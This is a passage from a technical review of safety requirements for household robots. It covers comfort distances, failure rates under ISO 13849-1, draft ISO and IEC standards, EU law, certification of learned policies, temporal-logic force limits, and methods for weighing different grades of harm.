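where a₀ sets the highest rating and σ sets how far away the robot has to be before comfort levels off. Distance explained half of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.50).

In a second experiment, 22 people walked near a wheeled robot 1.2 m tall that moved at 0.35 to 1.7 m/s. Distance explained 26% of the variation in comfort ratings, and speed explained 9%. People were less comfortable when the robot overtook them (average rating 4.6) than when it came towards them and passed (5.5).

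Direction mattered in other studies too. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* found that the space people want around them is not circular. Neggers and colleagues add that passing behind a standing person was the least comfortable. In *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025), participants wanted more distance from a robot that approached from the front. For robots that follow people, *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* reports that people were more comfortable at social than at personal distance (partial η² = 0.22), but judging by its statistics, it had only 18 participants.

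Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, campuses and public places. Neggers and colleagues recruited from a university database of mainly students, and nobody in their second experiment was over 35. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite a study of first encounters in which many adults stopped within the personal zone and children stayed further back. They also cite follow-up research in which people who had met the robot before came closer. After a few months, a family may therefore stand much closer to its robot than these studies suggest, while a visiting child may keep away. Testing this would require long studies in homes and care facilities.

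### Feeling safe and being safe

A robot that couldn't injure people can still startle them. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) asked 29 adults to complete a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm sometimes approached and stopped up to 25 cm in front of the tablet. It moved at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two observers then checked videos of the trials for signs such as blinking, jerking shoulders and freezing.

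The team used the results to build a controller that slows the arm when it is too likely to startle someone at the current distance. In a test with 11 people, the controller prevented startle in five of six cases. Preventing startle also matters for physical safety, because someone who flinches while holding a hot pan can burn themselves even if the robot never touches them. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* similarly warns that neglecting how safe people feel can lead to physical safety violations.

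People can also feel comfortable at a distance that is too short for the robot to stop. Neggers and colleagues chose a comfort rating of 6 out of 7 as an example of an acceptable level, and Pepper reached it with a gap of about 36 cm between its body and the person's. A robot moving at Pepper's speed, with the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, needs a protective distance of about 87 cm. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues mention a study in which 40% of participants were comfortable with a mechanical-looking robot less than 45 cm away.

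Driving more slowly does not always make people more comfortable either. In their second experiment, Neggers and colleagues found that participants gave a robot passing more than 80 cm away higher comfort ratings when it moved at 0.8 m/s than at 0.35 m/s. They suggest that participants may have found it awkward to wait for the slow robot or wondered why it was so slow.

In a virtual-reality study, *The Influence of Robot Descriptions and Distraction on Proxemics* (2025), people who thought the robot was heavier felt less safe. A lightweight-looking shell could therefore make a heavy robot feel safer without changing its effective mass.

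Comfort ratings are a good basis for limits on discomfort, which is grade 1 on the harm scale. They can justify giving people more room or approaching them more predictably, but not shortening the stopping distance.

### Labelling both closeness and force

To test or train software that monitors risk, developers need recordings of both harmless and harmful close contact. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,431 laser scans of a person working with a robot arm. The recordings cover handing over boxes, polishing them and standing nearby, with a safe version and a staged-collision version of each. Trackers record the positions of the person's head, shoulders and hands. Each scan has labels for the potential for a collision and the estimated force on the person.

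Labeling both distance and force separates situations that would look the same with only one of the labels. In a normal handover, the person's hand touches the gripper, so a measure of distance alone would mark the handover as dangerous. Force alone gives no warning before contact, and it also rises when the robot picks up a box or touches the table.

Plahl and colleagues estimate the force from the arm's joints. They subtract the torques that a model of the arm predicts from the measured torques, and convert the difference into a force at the gripper:

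F_ext = (Jᵀ)⁺(τ_measured − τ_model)

J is the arm's Jacobian matrix, and the superscript + marks a pseudoinverse, which is necessary because the arm has seven joints. The model leaves out the weight of the gripper and its load, so the estimate is wrong by a few newtons even when nobody touches the arm. Plahl and colleagues warn that unmodelled loads could hide a real contact or make the software misclassify it.

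The LiHRA dataset is a useful template for home data, but it is industrial and contains only about seven minutes of recordings, with three accidental collisions, all acted. The laser scanner stood 13 m from the robot to get the best view. A home version would need children, furniture that blocks the view, and labels for what the robot is holding.

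## What safety standards require of a home robot

A robot that must slow to 0.45 m/s whenever somebody is a metre away needs a speed limiter, and the limiter can fail. The limiter is a safety function, a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Machinery standards already grade safety functions, requiring greater reliability where a failure could cause worse injury.

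### From severity to a performance level

The usual method comes from ISO 13849-1, which sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for Germany's accident insurers, explains the current edition. The designer takes one safety function at a time, imagines the machine without it, and makes three choices.

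Severity is S1 if the injury would normally heal, and S2 if it would normally be permanent or fatal. A related ISO guide draws the line at two days off work. Exposure is F2 if people enter the danger area more than once every 15 minutes, or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's running time there, and F1 otherwise. Avoidance is P1 if a person could get out of the way under some conditions, and P2 if they hardly could. Together, the choices give the required level:

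| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

Without its speed limiter, a robot carrying tea through a narrow kitchen could knock a grandmother over and break her hip (S2), and somebody is often in the room (F2). To judge whether a person could avoid the harm, designers rate five factors, including the user's training, the machine's speed and the space for stepping aside. Three middling ratings, or a single bad one, point to P2. Untrained users, a speed between 0.25 and 1 m/s and a cramped room are enough for that rating. The limiter therefore needs level e, the same as the safety functions of an industrial paper cutter whose blade can sever a hand.

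A software speed limit does not improve the avoidance rating, because the software may be the part that fails. Only physical limits count, such as a motor that cannot drive the arm above a certain speed. Designers may also assume that protection works if it is independent of the control system. If padding and a low mass limited the worst injury to a bruise, S2 would become S1 and the requirement would drop from level e to level c.

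ISO 13849-1 also lets designers go one level lower if they can show that a hazardous event is unlikely, for example from the accident record of comparable machines. Home humanoids are too new to have such a record.

The method is coarse because it has only two classes of severity. A broken wrist keeps most people off work for more than two days, so harm grades 4 and 5 both count as S2, and preventing a wrist fracture requires the same reliability as preventing a death. Days off work are also a poor measure of harm to a toddler or a pensioner. A specification for homes needs to divide the most severe harms more finely.

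### Failure rates across a fleet

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, so needless stops do not count. The last column of the table applies these rates to a million robots that each run eight hours a day.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per day in the fleet |
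|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 80 to 800 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 24 to 80 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 to 24 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 to 8 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 to 0.8 |

The boundary between levels c and d is one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that runs eight hours a day would have one about every 340 years on average. A fleet of a million such robots would have about eight a day, and a fleet of 10,000, the number 1X hopes to build in its factory's first year, would have one about every 12 days. These figures are for one safety function, and a robot may have ten.

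A failed safety function has not yet hurt anybody. For an injury, the robot must need the function before anyone notices the fault, then hit someone, and hit them hard enough:

injuries per day = failures per day × p(needed before repair) × p(contact | needed) × p(injury | contact)

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10. Eight failures a day then cause about three injuries every two years across the fleet. If the robots never test their own limiters, a broken one stays broken until the robot needs it. The first probability then rises to nearly 1, and the fleet injures about 15 people a year. Self-tests therefore matter as much as good components. The formula leaves out injuries that happen while every safety function is working, for example because the limit was set too high.

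A safety function runs from sensor to logic to motors, and Hauke and colleagues explain that designers add up the failure rates of all these parts. This makes it harder for a robot with many joints to meet a strict limit. Suppose the sensor fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the logic at 2 × 10⁻⁸ and each joint's drive at 3 × 10⁻⁸. An arm with seven joints totals 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is level d. A humanoid with 30 joints and equally good parts totals 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. Designers may leave out drives that cannot endanger a person where they are standing, but this helps less with a falling robot than with a trapped hand.

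Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but it lets a raised arm drop. In such cases the safety assessment also covers the motors, and the machine may need a mechanical brake.

### Standards for personal care and household robots

The main standard for robots that help people at home is ISO 13482. Its first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is still current. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. A humanoid that fetches tea would be a mobile servant robot. The manufacturer must address each type's hazards through safe design, protective measures and information for the user.

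ISO has been revising the standard for years. According to the proposal for the revision, on the British standards body BSI's page *Robotics*, the first edition gave too little coverage to hazards specific to each type of robot, and its requirements did not fully reflect which parts robot makers could buy. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), no longer covers robots that carry people, but it now covers service robots at work as well as at home. It adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and has a binding annex on the performance of safety functions. Designers who use ISO's data on approach speeds and body dimensions must consider whether the data suit children and older people.

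ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. Its catalogue still listed the draft as awaiting approval in mid-2026, and there is no sign that ISO has published it since. A manufacturer that launches a robot now therefore has to work from a standard written before learned policies controlled household robots.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the safety standards for household appliances, is preparing IEC 63682, a standard for indoor household robots. The draft covers foreseeable hazards to all persons from mains- and battery-powered robots, according to *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) from VDE, the German electrical standards body. Germany's comment period ended in July 2026. BSI's original proposal, *Household and similar electrical appliances*, was written because some appliances that people used to operate by hand now run on their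 own. It excluded robot vacuums, lawnmowers and any robot covered by ISO 13482.

A general-purpose robot fits this division badly because it might be an appliance while folding laundry and a personal care robot while helping somebody out of a chair. ISO's draft sensibly applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them falls within the draft's scope.

UL 3300, a published North American standard, requires that a robot cause no danger to people or its surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*. But its scope, as given in UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), excludes robots intended to treat, steady or move people at home. The standard could therefore cover a robot that chats and carries a cup, but not one that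 helps its owner stand up.

None of these standards was written mainly for machines that must keep balancing to stay upright. ISO 25785-1 will be the first, but it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. For household robots, it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. The component maker Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025, and gives a three-year timeline. A version for homes would presumably come later. ISO's draft for service robots partly covers the hazard, with clauses on stability while a robot travels, carries loads or collides with something.

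### European and Chinese rules

Standards are mostly voluntary, and the European Union's binding rules are in its legislation. The Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess and reduce the risks of their machines. It exempts domestic appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical safety or radio equipment. It is unclear whether a humanoid that does the laundry is such an appliance, although ISO's draft includes annexes that relate its requirements to the machinery laws.

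The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and the duties for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this amendment also moves machinery to a section of the Act where the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly. In principle, the manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act.

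The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. If a home robot counts as machinery, its maker should pay more attention to those requirements than to the August 2028 deadline. The European Union also now lets member states allow real-world tests of such products under a plan agreed between the manufacturer and the authorities. That could provide a legal route for trials in private homes.

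In early 2026, a committee under China's industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot standards, one part of which covers safety and ethics. Such a framework lists the standards that committees should write and does not set limits that a robot must meet.

### Numbers in the standard or the maker's judgement

ISO 13482 gives no figure for how hard a home robot may bump into someone. In 2014, ISO noted that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed. The manufacturer has to set the limit through its own risk assessment. Test methods are in a separate technical report, ISO (2020), which is non-binding guidance.

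The definitions in the ISO draft keep this approach. The draft defines an "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits and a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, without giving a number for either.

Two careful manufacturers can set very different limits. In the earlier chest example, the robot could move about two and a half times as fast under the impact limit in ISO 10218-2 as under the stricter limit that Behrens and colleagues propose. A manufacturer could adopt either limit and write a respectable risk assessment, and the packaging would not show buyers the difference. Bystanders have even less say than buyers. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that ISO 13482 lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders, and call for a new standard. They are writing about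 public spaces, but a visiting neighbour is in much the same position.

There are, however, good reasons for caution about putting numerical limits in a standard. The available limits are based on healthy adults. If a standard adopted them, a manufacturer could meet them, declare its robot safe and sell it to a family with a toddler. Binding limits would also increase the effect of the committee's choice of a typical user, which Lee criticises. Standards change slowly, so a poor limit could stay in force for a decade.

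A limit on contact force lets manufacturers choose how to meet it, such as with padding, a lighter arm or a lower speed. This fits the approach of the group working on balancing robots, which Novanta reports wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. The concern that detailed rules will hold back better designs is a fair objection to rules about motors or materials, but not to contact limits.

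ISO could make the test methods binding before it settles the limits. If every manufacturer had to measure the force of the same collisions with the same instruments and publish the results, buyers and regulators could compare robots even without agreed limits. The standard could then set provisional limits at the low end of the range the evidence supports, and let a manufacturer exceed one only if it has data on the people its robot will serve.

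### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

A manufacturer that tried to certify the learned policy itself as a safety function would be applying ISO 13849-1 to a kind of software the standard was not made for. Engineers normally develop safety software by turning a written specification into a system design, then separate modules and finally code, testing the result at each stage. Hauke and colleagues recommend tracing every requirement forwards and backwards through this process. An inspector could not trace a requirement to slow down near children through a neural network, because no module contains that instruction.

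A neural network's errors also differ from hardware faults. A relay wears out at a rate its maker can measure, but a network that mistakes a crouching child for a laundry basket will do so whenever it is given the same image, so its error rate depends on how often such images occur in a particular home. Engineers often protect against hardware faults by installing two channels and comparing them, but two copies of the same network make the same mistake. Testing alone could in theory show that the errors are rare enough, but it would take an enormous number of trials.

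Designers usually keep the policy out of the safety functions and put a simpler certified layer beneath it. Many factory machines already pair a small safety-related part with a much larger control system for normal operation. In a home robot, the policy proposes a motion, and a safety controller checks the robot's speed, joint torques and distance from people against fixed limits. These checks require no information about the robot's task. If the robot violates a limit, the controller brakes it or brings it to another safe state.

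This works well for quantities that a certified sensor can measure, but it is much harder when the limit depends on who is in the room. If the safety controller allows more force when a learned model reports that only adults are present, the model becomes part of the safety function, because its mistake can remove the protection. It then needs the same performance level as the rest of that function. A model that can only tighten the limits avoids this problem, since the certified limit still applies when the model is wrong. The certified layer should therefore hold the strict default limits and relax them only on evidence from a certified source, such as a button that an adult holds down.

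European law gives manufacturers another reason to keep the learned policy separate from the safety functions. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A policy that never performs a safety function avoids this requirement. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of self-evolving systems as central to the new rules. The regulation's wording leaves unclear whether it covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after training, as they will in many robots between updates.

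### After a software update

Home robots will receive new policies over the internet, perhaps every few weeks. If an update doesn't change the certified layer, the evidence for that layer can remain valid, but only while the assumptions behind it hold. An update that teaches the robot to make tea adds a scald hazard, so the manufacturer has to repeat the risk assessment. Some single-channel safety functions also depend on self-tests that run at least 100 times as often as the robot needs the function. An update that makes the robot clumsier could break that condition, because the robot would need the function more often.

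Under the Machinery Regulation, a change made after sale, including a software change, counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require further protective measures. The business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. For older machines in Germany, Hauke and colleagues note that changes that improve safety generally do not count as substantial, but that changes to the control system need individual assessment.

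The condition about planning could become a loophole, because a manufacturer that announces monthly updates at launch might argue that it planned all of them, however much they change the robot's behaviour. A home specification should require new tests whenever an update changes how the robot moves, what it can carry or whom it may touch.

Updates also break the fleet arithmetic's assumption that failures are independent and spread over time, because a bad update puts the same fault into every robot on the same day. Releasing it first to 1,000 robots for a week gives 56,000 hours of use. If the fault never appears, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it occurs less than once in about 19,000 hours. Across a million robots, that could still mean around 430 occurrences a day. Releasing the update to 10,000 robots and then 100,000, for a week each, would lower this limit on the fault rate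 about tenfold at each step if the fault still didn't appear.

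## Combining the limits into one graded specification

A robot carrying tea past a toddler has to respect limits in newtons, degrees Celsius, metres and metres per second at once. To check them together, its software needs the limits on a common scale and in a form it can read. The software also needs a rule for what to do when the robot is about to break a limit.

### One margin for every quantity

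For contact force, the safety margin is ρ = 1 − F/F_max. Pagliarani and colleagues note that analogous margins work for other measures of mechanical loading, including pressure and transferred energy:

ρ_p = 1 − p/p_max and ρ_U = 1 − U/U_max

They add that heat, sharp edges and clamping need criteria of their own. Temperature does not fit the same formula because its zero point is arbitrary. If the limit for a ceramic mug is 56°C and the mug is at 50°C, then 1 − T/T_max gives 0.11 in Celsius and 0.08 in Fahrenheit. Measuring from skin temperature, about 33°C, removes the problem:

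ρ_T = (T_max − T) / (T_max − T_skin)

The mug then has a margin of 0.26 in either unit. For distance, more is safer, so the fraction turns round. If S is the current distance and S_p the protective separation distance,

ρ_S = S/S_p − 1

At 0.5 m/s, the robot with the full mug needs 1.28 m to stop in time. If someone is 0.96 m away, the margin is −0.25 and the robot is too close for its speed. The overall margin is the smallest of the separate margins, so a good margin for the mug's temperature cannot offset a bad one for a hard bump.

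A positive margin means the contact is within the limit for every quantity, but margins of the same size are not equivalent across quantities. Soft tissue stores energy in proportion to the square of the force, so a contact at 80% of the force limit has a force margin of 0.20 and an energy margin of 0.36. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for VLA models in simulation, scores violations on a shared scale from 0 at the limit to 1 at a "severe" value, which it sets at twice the limit. Under a 200 N limit, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores the maximum of 1.

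The same score can represent different amounts of harm. A cup tilted to 30° scores 1 whether it holds cold water or boiling water. The score helps a developer find the robot's worst behaviour against each limit, but the specification has to record the harm grade separately.

### Limits that depend on the situation

ISO's force limits vary by body region but are otherwise fixed, as *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) points out. A home specification also has to account for the person and the object.

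For blunt contact, the person can enter as a factor:

F_max = k_person × F_region

If the factor for a toddler is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the limit for the face falls from 65 N to about 32 N. The object a robot is holding determines which margins apply rather than acting as another factor. No multiplier can convert a limit for a blunt knuckle into a limit for a knife, and tea at 85°C can burn someone without any contact force. A full mug adds limits on tilt, acceleration and temperature, and a knife adds a rule about where the blade points.

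Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, a tool for checking simulated robots, store each requirement as a short text record with a name, a formula and any constants. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes each hazard by its type, source and severity. A record for a home robot could combine the two and add a few fields:

```
name: blunt contact with a hand that can recoil
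person: adult
region: hand
object: none
harm_grade: 2
formula: F < PEAK and once[0,0.5s](F < HOLD)
constants: PEAK = 280 N, HOLD = 140 N
max_probability: 1 per 100 hours   (chosen for illustration)
fallback: stop pushing and draw back
evidence: ISO limits, healthy adults
```

The evidence field shows a tester which limits come from measurements and whom the researchers measured. Here, the tester would see a reason not to apply the record to a child.

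The software also has to suspend a limit when a task requires breaking it. In SafeVLA-Bench, a tilt limit applies to carrying a bottle but not to sliding it into a wine rack. When a task combines two jobs, a limit that one job suspends stays off for the whole task, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they can miss violations as a result. A robot that pours tea and then carries the cup across the room would therefore have no tilt limit while carrying it. A home specification should suspend the limit only while the spout is above the cup.

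The limit itself can also be wrong for the object. Fan and colleagues describe their 15° tilt limit as a conservative stand-in for a spill, but the mug in the earlier example, filled to 1 cm below the rim, overflows at 14°.

### Limits over time

A force limit is incomplete without a duration, because people tolerate a brief knock better than a long squeeze. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. An STL formula combines simple comparisons, such as "the force is below 140 N", using "and", "not" and operators that refer to a window of time.

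Every formula also has a numerical score, called its robustness, which is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it does not. The scoring rules are simple:

- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two scores.
- For "A throughout the window", take the smallest score that A had in the window.
- For "A at least once in the window", take the largest.
- For "not A", reverse the sign.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit give a formula that fits ISO's limits for the hand and the chest:

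(F < 280) ∧ once[0, 0.5 s](F < 140)

The specification requires the force to be below 280 N now and to have been below 140 N at some moment in the last half-second. If this holds at every moment, the force can exceed 140 N for no more than half a second at a time.

Suppose a bump reaches 200 N and lasts a tenth of a second. At the peak, the first part scores 280 − 200 = 80. The second part scores 140 − 0 = 140, because the force was zero just before the bump. The smaller score is 80, so the bump passes. A steady press of 160 N also passes at first, but after half a second the second part's score falls to 140 − 160 = −20, and the press fails.

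Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied the formula to simulated robots turning on a stove. With a flat limit of 140 N, 42 of 49 successful runs by the VLA model OpenVLA-OFT exceeded it, all while a robot finger pressed the stove's button. With the timed formula, 15 runs broke the limit, 14 of them through sustained presses. The force was on a button, so the result is not evidence about injuries, but it shows how a time window separates knocks from squeezes.

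The formula would allow a robot to hit somebody with 250 N four times a second, because the half-second count would restart each time the force dropped between blows. A specification for homes therefore needs to limit the number of contacts too. Zhang and colleagues also list limits on how fast the force rises and on its impulse, which is force added up over time.

STL is precise, but few householders or care workers could check a formula. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) cites user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret such formulas, though it notes that experts usually write them. Each record should include a plain-language sentence beside the formula, so that a nurse or a parent can notice if a rule omits something.

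### Acting on a pessimistic estimate

A simulator gives the exact force and distance at every step, but a real robot has delayed and noisy sensors and has to predict what will happen next. It therefore needs the pessimistic estimate that Pagliarani and colleagues propose, which is a lower quantile of the margin. For a proposed action a, let ρ_min be the smallest margin that occurs while the robot carries it out. The estimate L_α(a) satisfies

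P(ρ_min < L_α(a)) ≤ α

If the estimate is sound and the robot uses its fallback whenever L_α(a) is zero or less, the chance that an approved action breaks the limit is at most α.

Suppose the robot plans to pass the grandmother at 0.3 m/s and predicts a margin of 0.30. In 1,000 rehearsals, the true margin fell more than 0.35 below the prediction in 10 cases, or 1%. With α at 1%, the pessimistic estimate is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05, so the robot must not pass at that speed. At 0.2 m/s, the predicted margin is 0.45 and the pessimistic estimate is 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10, so it may pass.

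*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies the same idea to whole formulas. Its method uses conformal prediction to set a range of possible motions, finds the lowest STL score within that range, and triggers a safety override if that score is negative.

The choice of α should depend on the grade. A 1% chance may be acceptable for brief discomfort, but a robot that makes 200 such checks a day could break the limit twice a day. For this reason, Pagliarani and colleagues call for a risk tolerance over a stated period. Stricter values require more rehearsals. The usual conformal method needs at least 1/α − 1, which is 99 for a 1% chance and 99,999 for 1 in 100,000. The guarantee is an average over conditions like those in the rehearsals, so the risk in a dim kitchen could be much higher.

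A robot can also achieve a low failure rate by rarely attempting anything. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) studies damaged robots that choose one of three routes or decline to travel. Its 5% risk target allows unsuitable choices on up to 5% of all missions, including declined ones. A robot that declined 90% of its missions could choose unsuitable routes on half of the rest and still meet the target. A home robot's maker should therefore report failures per attempted task, and report refusals separately.

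Pessimism does not help if the robot's sensors cannot detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a robot arm to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it passed 72°C. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the arm lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, but with only the ordinary camera, it failed in 85% of trials.

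In another test, the arm poured from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only software had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. With a touch sensor added to the gripper, this error occurred on only one movement. Kim and colleagues could make the camera-only systems safer by changing their training or adjusting their estimates, but this made the robots more cautious.

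The fallback needs limits too because, as Tsai and colleagues note, a robot holding a hot drink has to secure it before it can stop. Before each step, the robot should check that its fallback will still have a positive margin afterwards. Otherwise it could enter a gap between a counter and a toddler and be unable to back out safely. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest margin during recovery and the time the robot takes to return to a safe state, and listing separately any trials in which it never recovers.

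### Choosing between different harms

A positive margin means that an action keeps one limit, but the robot often has to choose between actions that carry small risks of different harms. Suppose plan A has a 10% chance of a painful bump (grade 2), and plan B has a 0.02% chance of a serious scald (grade 5). The choice depends on how the specification combines the grades.

| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
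|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, scald weight 300 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.0002 × 300 = 0.06 | B |
| Weighted sum, scald weight 1,000 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.0002 × 1,000 = 0.20 | A |
| Strict ranking by grade | No grade 5 risk | Some grade 5 risk | A |
| Cap of 1 in 100,000 on grade 5 | Within the cap | 20 times over the cap | A, if the bump is within the grade 2 cap |

**Weighted sum.** The robot multiplies the probability q_g of each grade of harm by a weight w_g, adds up the results, and takes the plan with the lowest total:

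J = Σ w_g q_g

A weighted sum takes account of every risk and always produces an answer. It also fits easily into ordinary planning software, because time and energy use can be added as further terms. But the weights are hard to choose. A scald weight of 300 means that one serious scald is as bad as 300 painful bumps, and in this case raising the weight to 500 reverses the decision. No experiment can establish which figure is right. A manufacturer that sells its robot on speed has a reason to choose a low weight, and a visitor who gets scalded never agreed to that choice.

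Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, show how much the weights matter. They simulated an arm that might drop an object while moving it across a table, and scored four paths by

cost = motion + w × Σ (probability of harm × severity)

The team preset the severity at 10 for some of the objects below and 2 for others. With w = 1, the path that minimized the objective had the highest predicted harm. Their figures imply that another path minimizes it once w exceeds about 1.2, and that the safest path does so only once w exceeds about 4.7.

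Errors in the probabilities can matter as much as the weights. In the simulated drops, the path that ranked best at w = 1 caused 14 times as much harm as one that needed 6% more motion, although the predictions for the two differed by less than a fifth. Each path had only about 15 drops, so the ratio is rough.

Under **strict ranking**, the robot first compares plans by their probability of grade 5 harm. It compares them on grade 4 only if they tie, and continues down the scale in the same way, so nobody has to decide how many bumps equal a scald. Halder and colleagues favour this approach for self-driving cars because suitable weights vary between situations and people easily misread them.

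A robot that follows a ranking of harms literally will be far too cautious about serious injury. Suppose one plan bruises somebody on every trip and has a 1.0 in a billion chance of serious injury, while another bruises nobody and has a 1.1 in a billion chance. The robot would choose the first plan, although nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to tell them apart.

Rounding solves most of this. Halder and colleagues assign each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into one binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. For example, suppose grades 5, 4 and 3 each have a level from 0 to 3. A plan with levels 0, 1 and 3 gets 00 01 11, or 7, and a plan with levels 0, 2 and 0 gets 00 10 00, or 8. The first plan is preferred because it has the lower risk at grade 4.

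*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) notes that no single score can exactly reproduce a strict ranking of two continuously varying quantities. The quantities therefore have to be rounded before they are combined into one score, and rounding can put two nearly identical plans on opposite sides of a boundary.

With **a cap for each grade**, the robot rejects any plan whose probability of causing grade g harm or worse exceeds a fixed limit for that grade. The graded requirement p_g ≤ P_g given at the start has this form, with probabilities measured per hour. In the example, the cap rules out plan B whether the scald weight is 300 or 1,000.

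European product-safety law links severity to probability in a similar way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how national authorities should judge the risk of a product on the market. A moderate injury, from which people recover within six months, makes the risk "serious" if its probability over the product's lifetime is above 1 in 100. The threshold is 1 in 1,000 for a severe injury, which normally means a hospital stay and lasting effects, and 1 in 10,000 for a life-threatening one. On the harm scale used here, the moderate injury corresponds roughly to grade 4 and the other two to grade 5.

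The cap of 1 in 100,000 is far too loose for those thresholds if it applies to each trip. A robot that carries ten hot drinks a day for ten years makes 36,500 trips, which would give it a 31% chance of seriously scalding somebody in its lifetime. Keeping that chance below 1 in 1,000 would require a per-trip cap of about 1 in 36.5 million. Testing that directly would take about 110 million trips without a scald.

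The regulation's method is more practical. It divides an accident into steps and multiplies their probabilities. For the tea, the steps might be that the robot misses the child, the mug tips, the lid fails, and the tea is hot enough to burn. Each step is much easier to test than the whole accident. But the probability of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier ones have happened. If poor light makes the robot both miss the child and trip over a toy, multiplying separately measured failure rates underestimates the probability of the accident.

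When a product could cause harm in several ways, the regulation uses the highest risk level among them and does not add the probabilities. A robot with ten ways to scald someone could therefore pass if each were just under the threshold. The requirement p_g ≤ P_g avoids this because p_g covers all causes together.

Caps have other weaknesses. They give a robot no reason to prefer a plan with no grade 5 risk to one just below the cap. If every plan exceeds a cap, the robot refuses the task, which can do harm if somebody needs their medicine. People still have to choose the caps, though a cap is easier to debate in public than a weight. A regulator can ask how many serious scalds a year are tolerable across a country, while few people could say whether a scald is 300 or 1,000 times as bad as a bump.

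Under a sensible specification, the robot would first reject every plan that exceeds a cap, then choose the remaining plan with the lowest weighted sum of discomfort, pain, minor injury and delay. Adults could adjust the weights on their own discomfort and pain, but a standards committee or regulator would set the caps on injury. If every plan breaks a cap, including the fallback, the robot would use the strict ranking to find the least bad one. A fixed penalty in the weighted sum is a poor substitute for a cap because the best penalty can depend on the risk target, as it did for unsuitable routes in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*.

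### Grading by the rule broken or by the injury

All these methods assume that the grades reflect how badly somebody would be hurt. Some published scales do not. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, sort safety violations by robots into three levels, which they list in descending order of potential harm:

- A violation is critical if a robot using a hazardous tool, such as a knife, comes closer to a person than a set distance.
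- It is dangerous if the arm or an object moves faster than a set speed near a person, or if the robot lets go of an object too early. Their example is handing over a cup of hot tea.
- It is risky if the robot touches something on a list of forbidden objects. This level assumes that nobody is in the robot's immediate area.

Applying the definitions to some household accidents gives odd results.

| Event | Level of Huang and colleagues | Harm grade |
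|---|---|---|
| A robot holding a table knife comes 1 cm too close and touches nobody | Critical | 0 |
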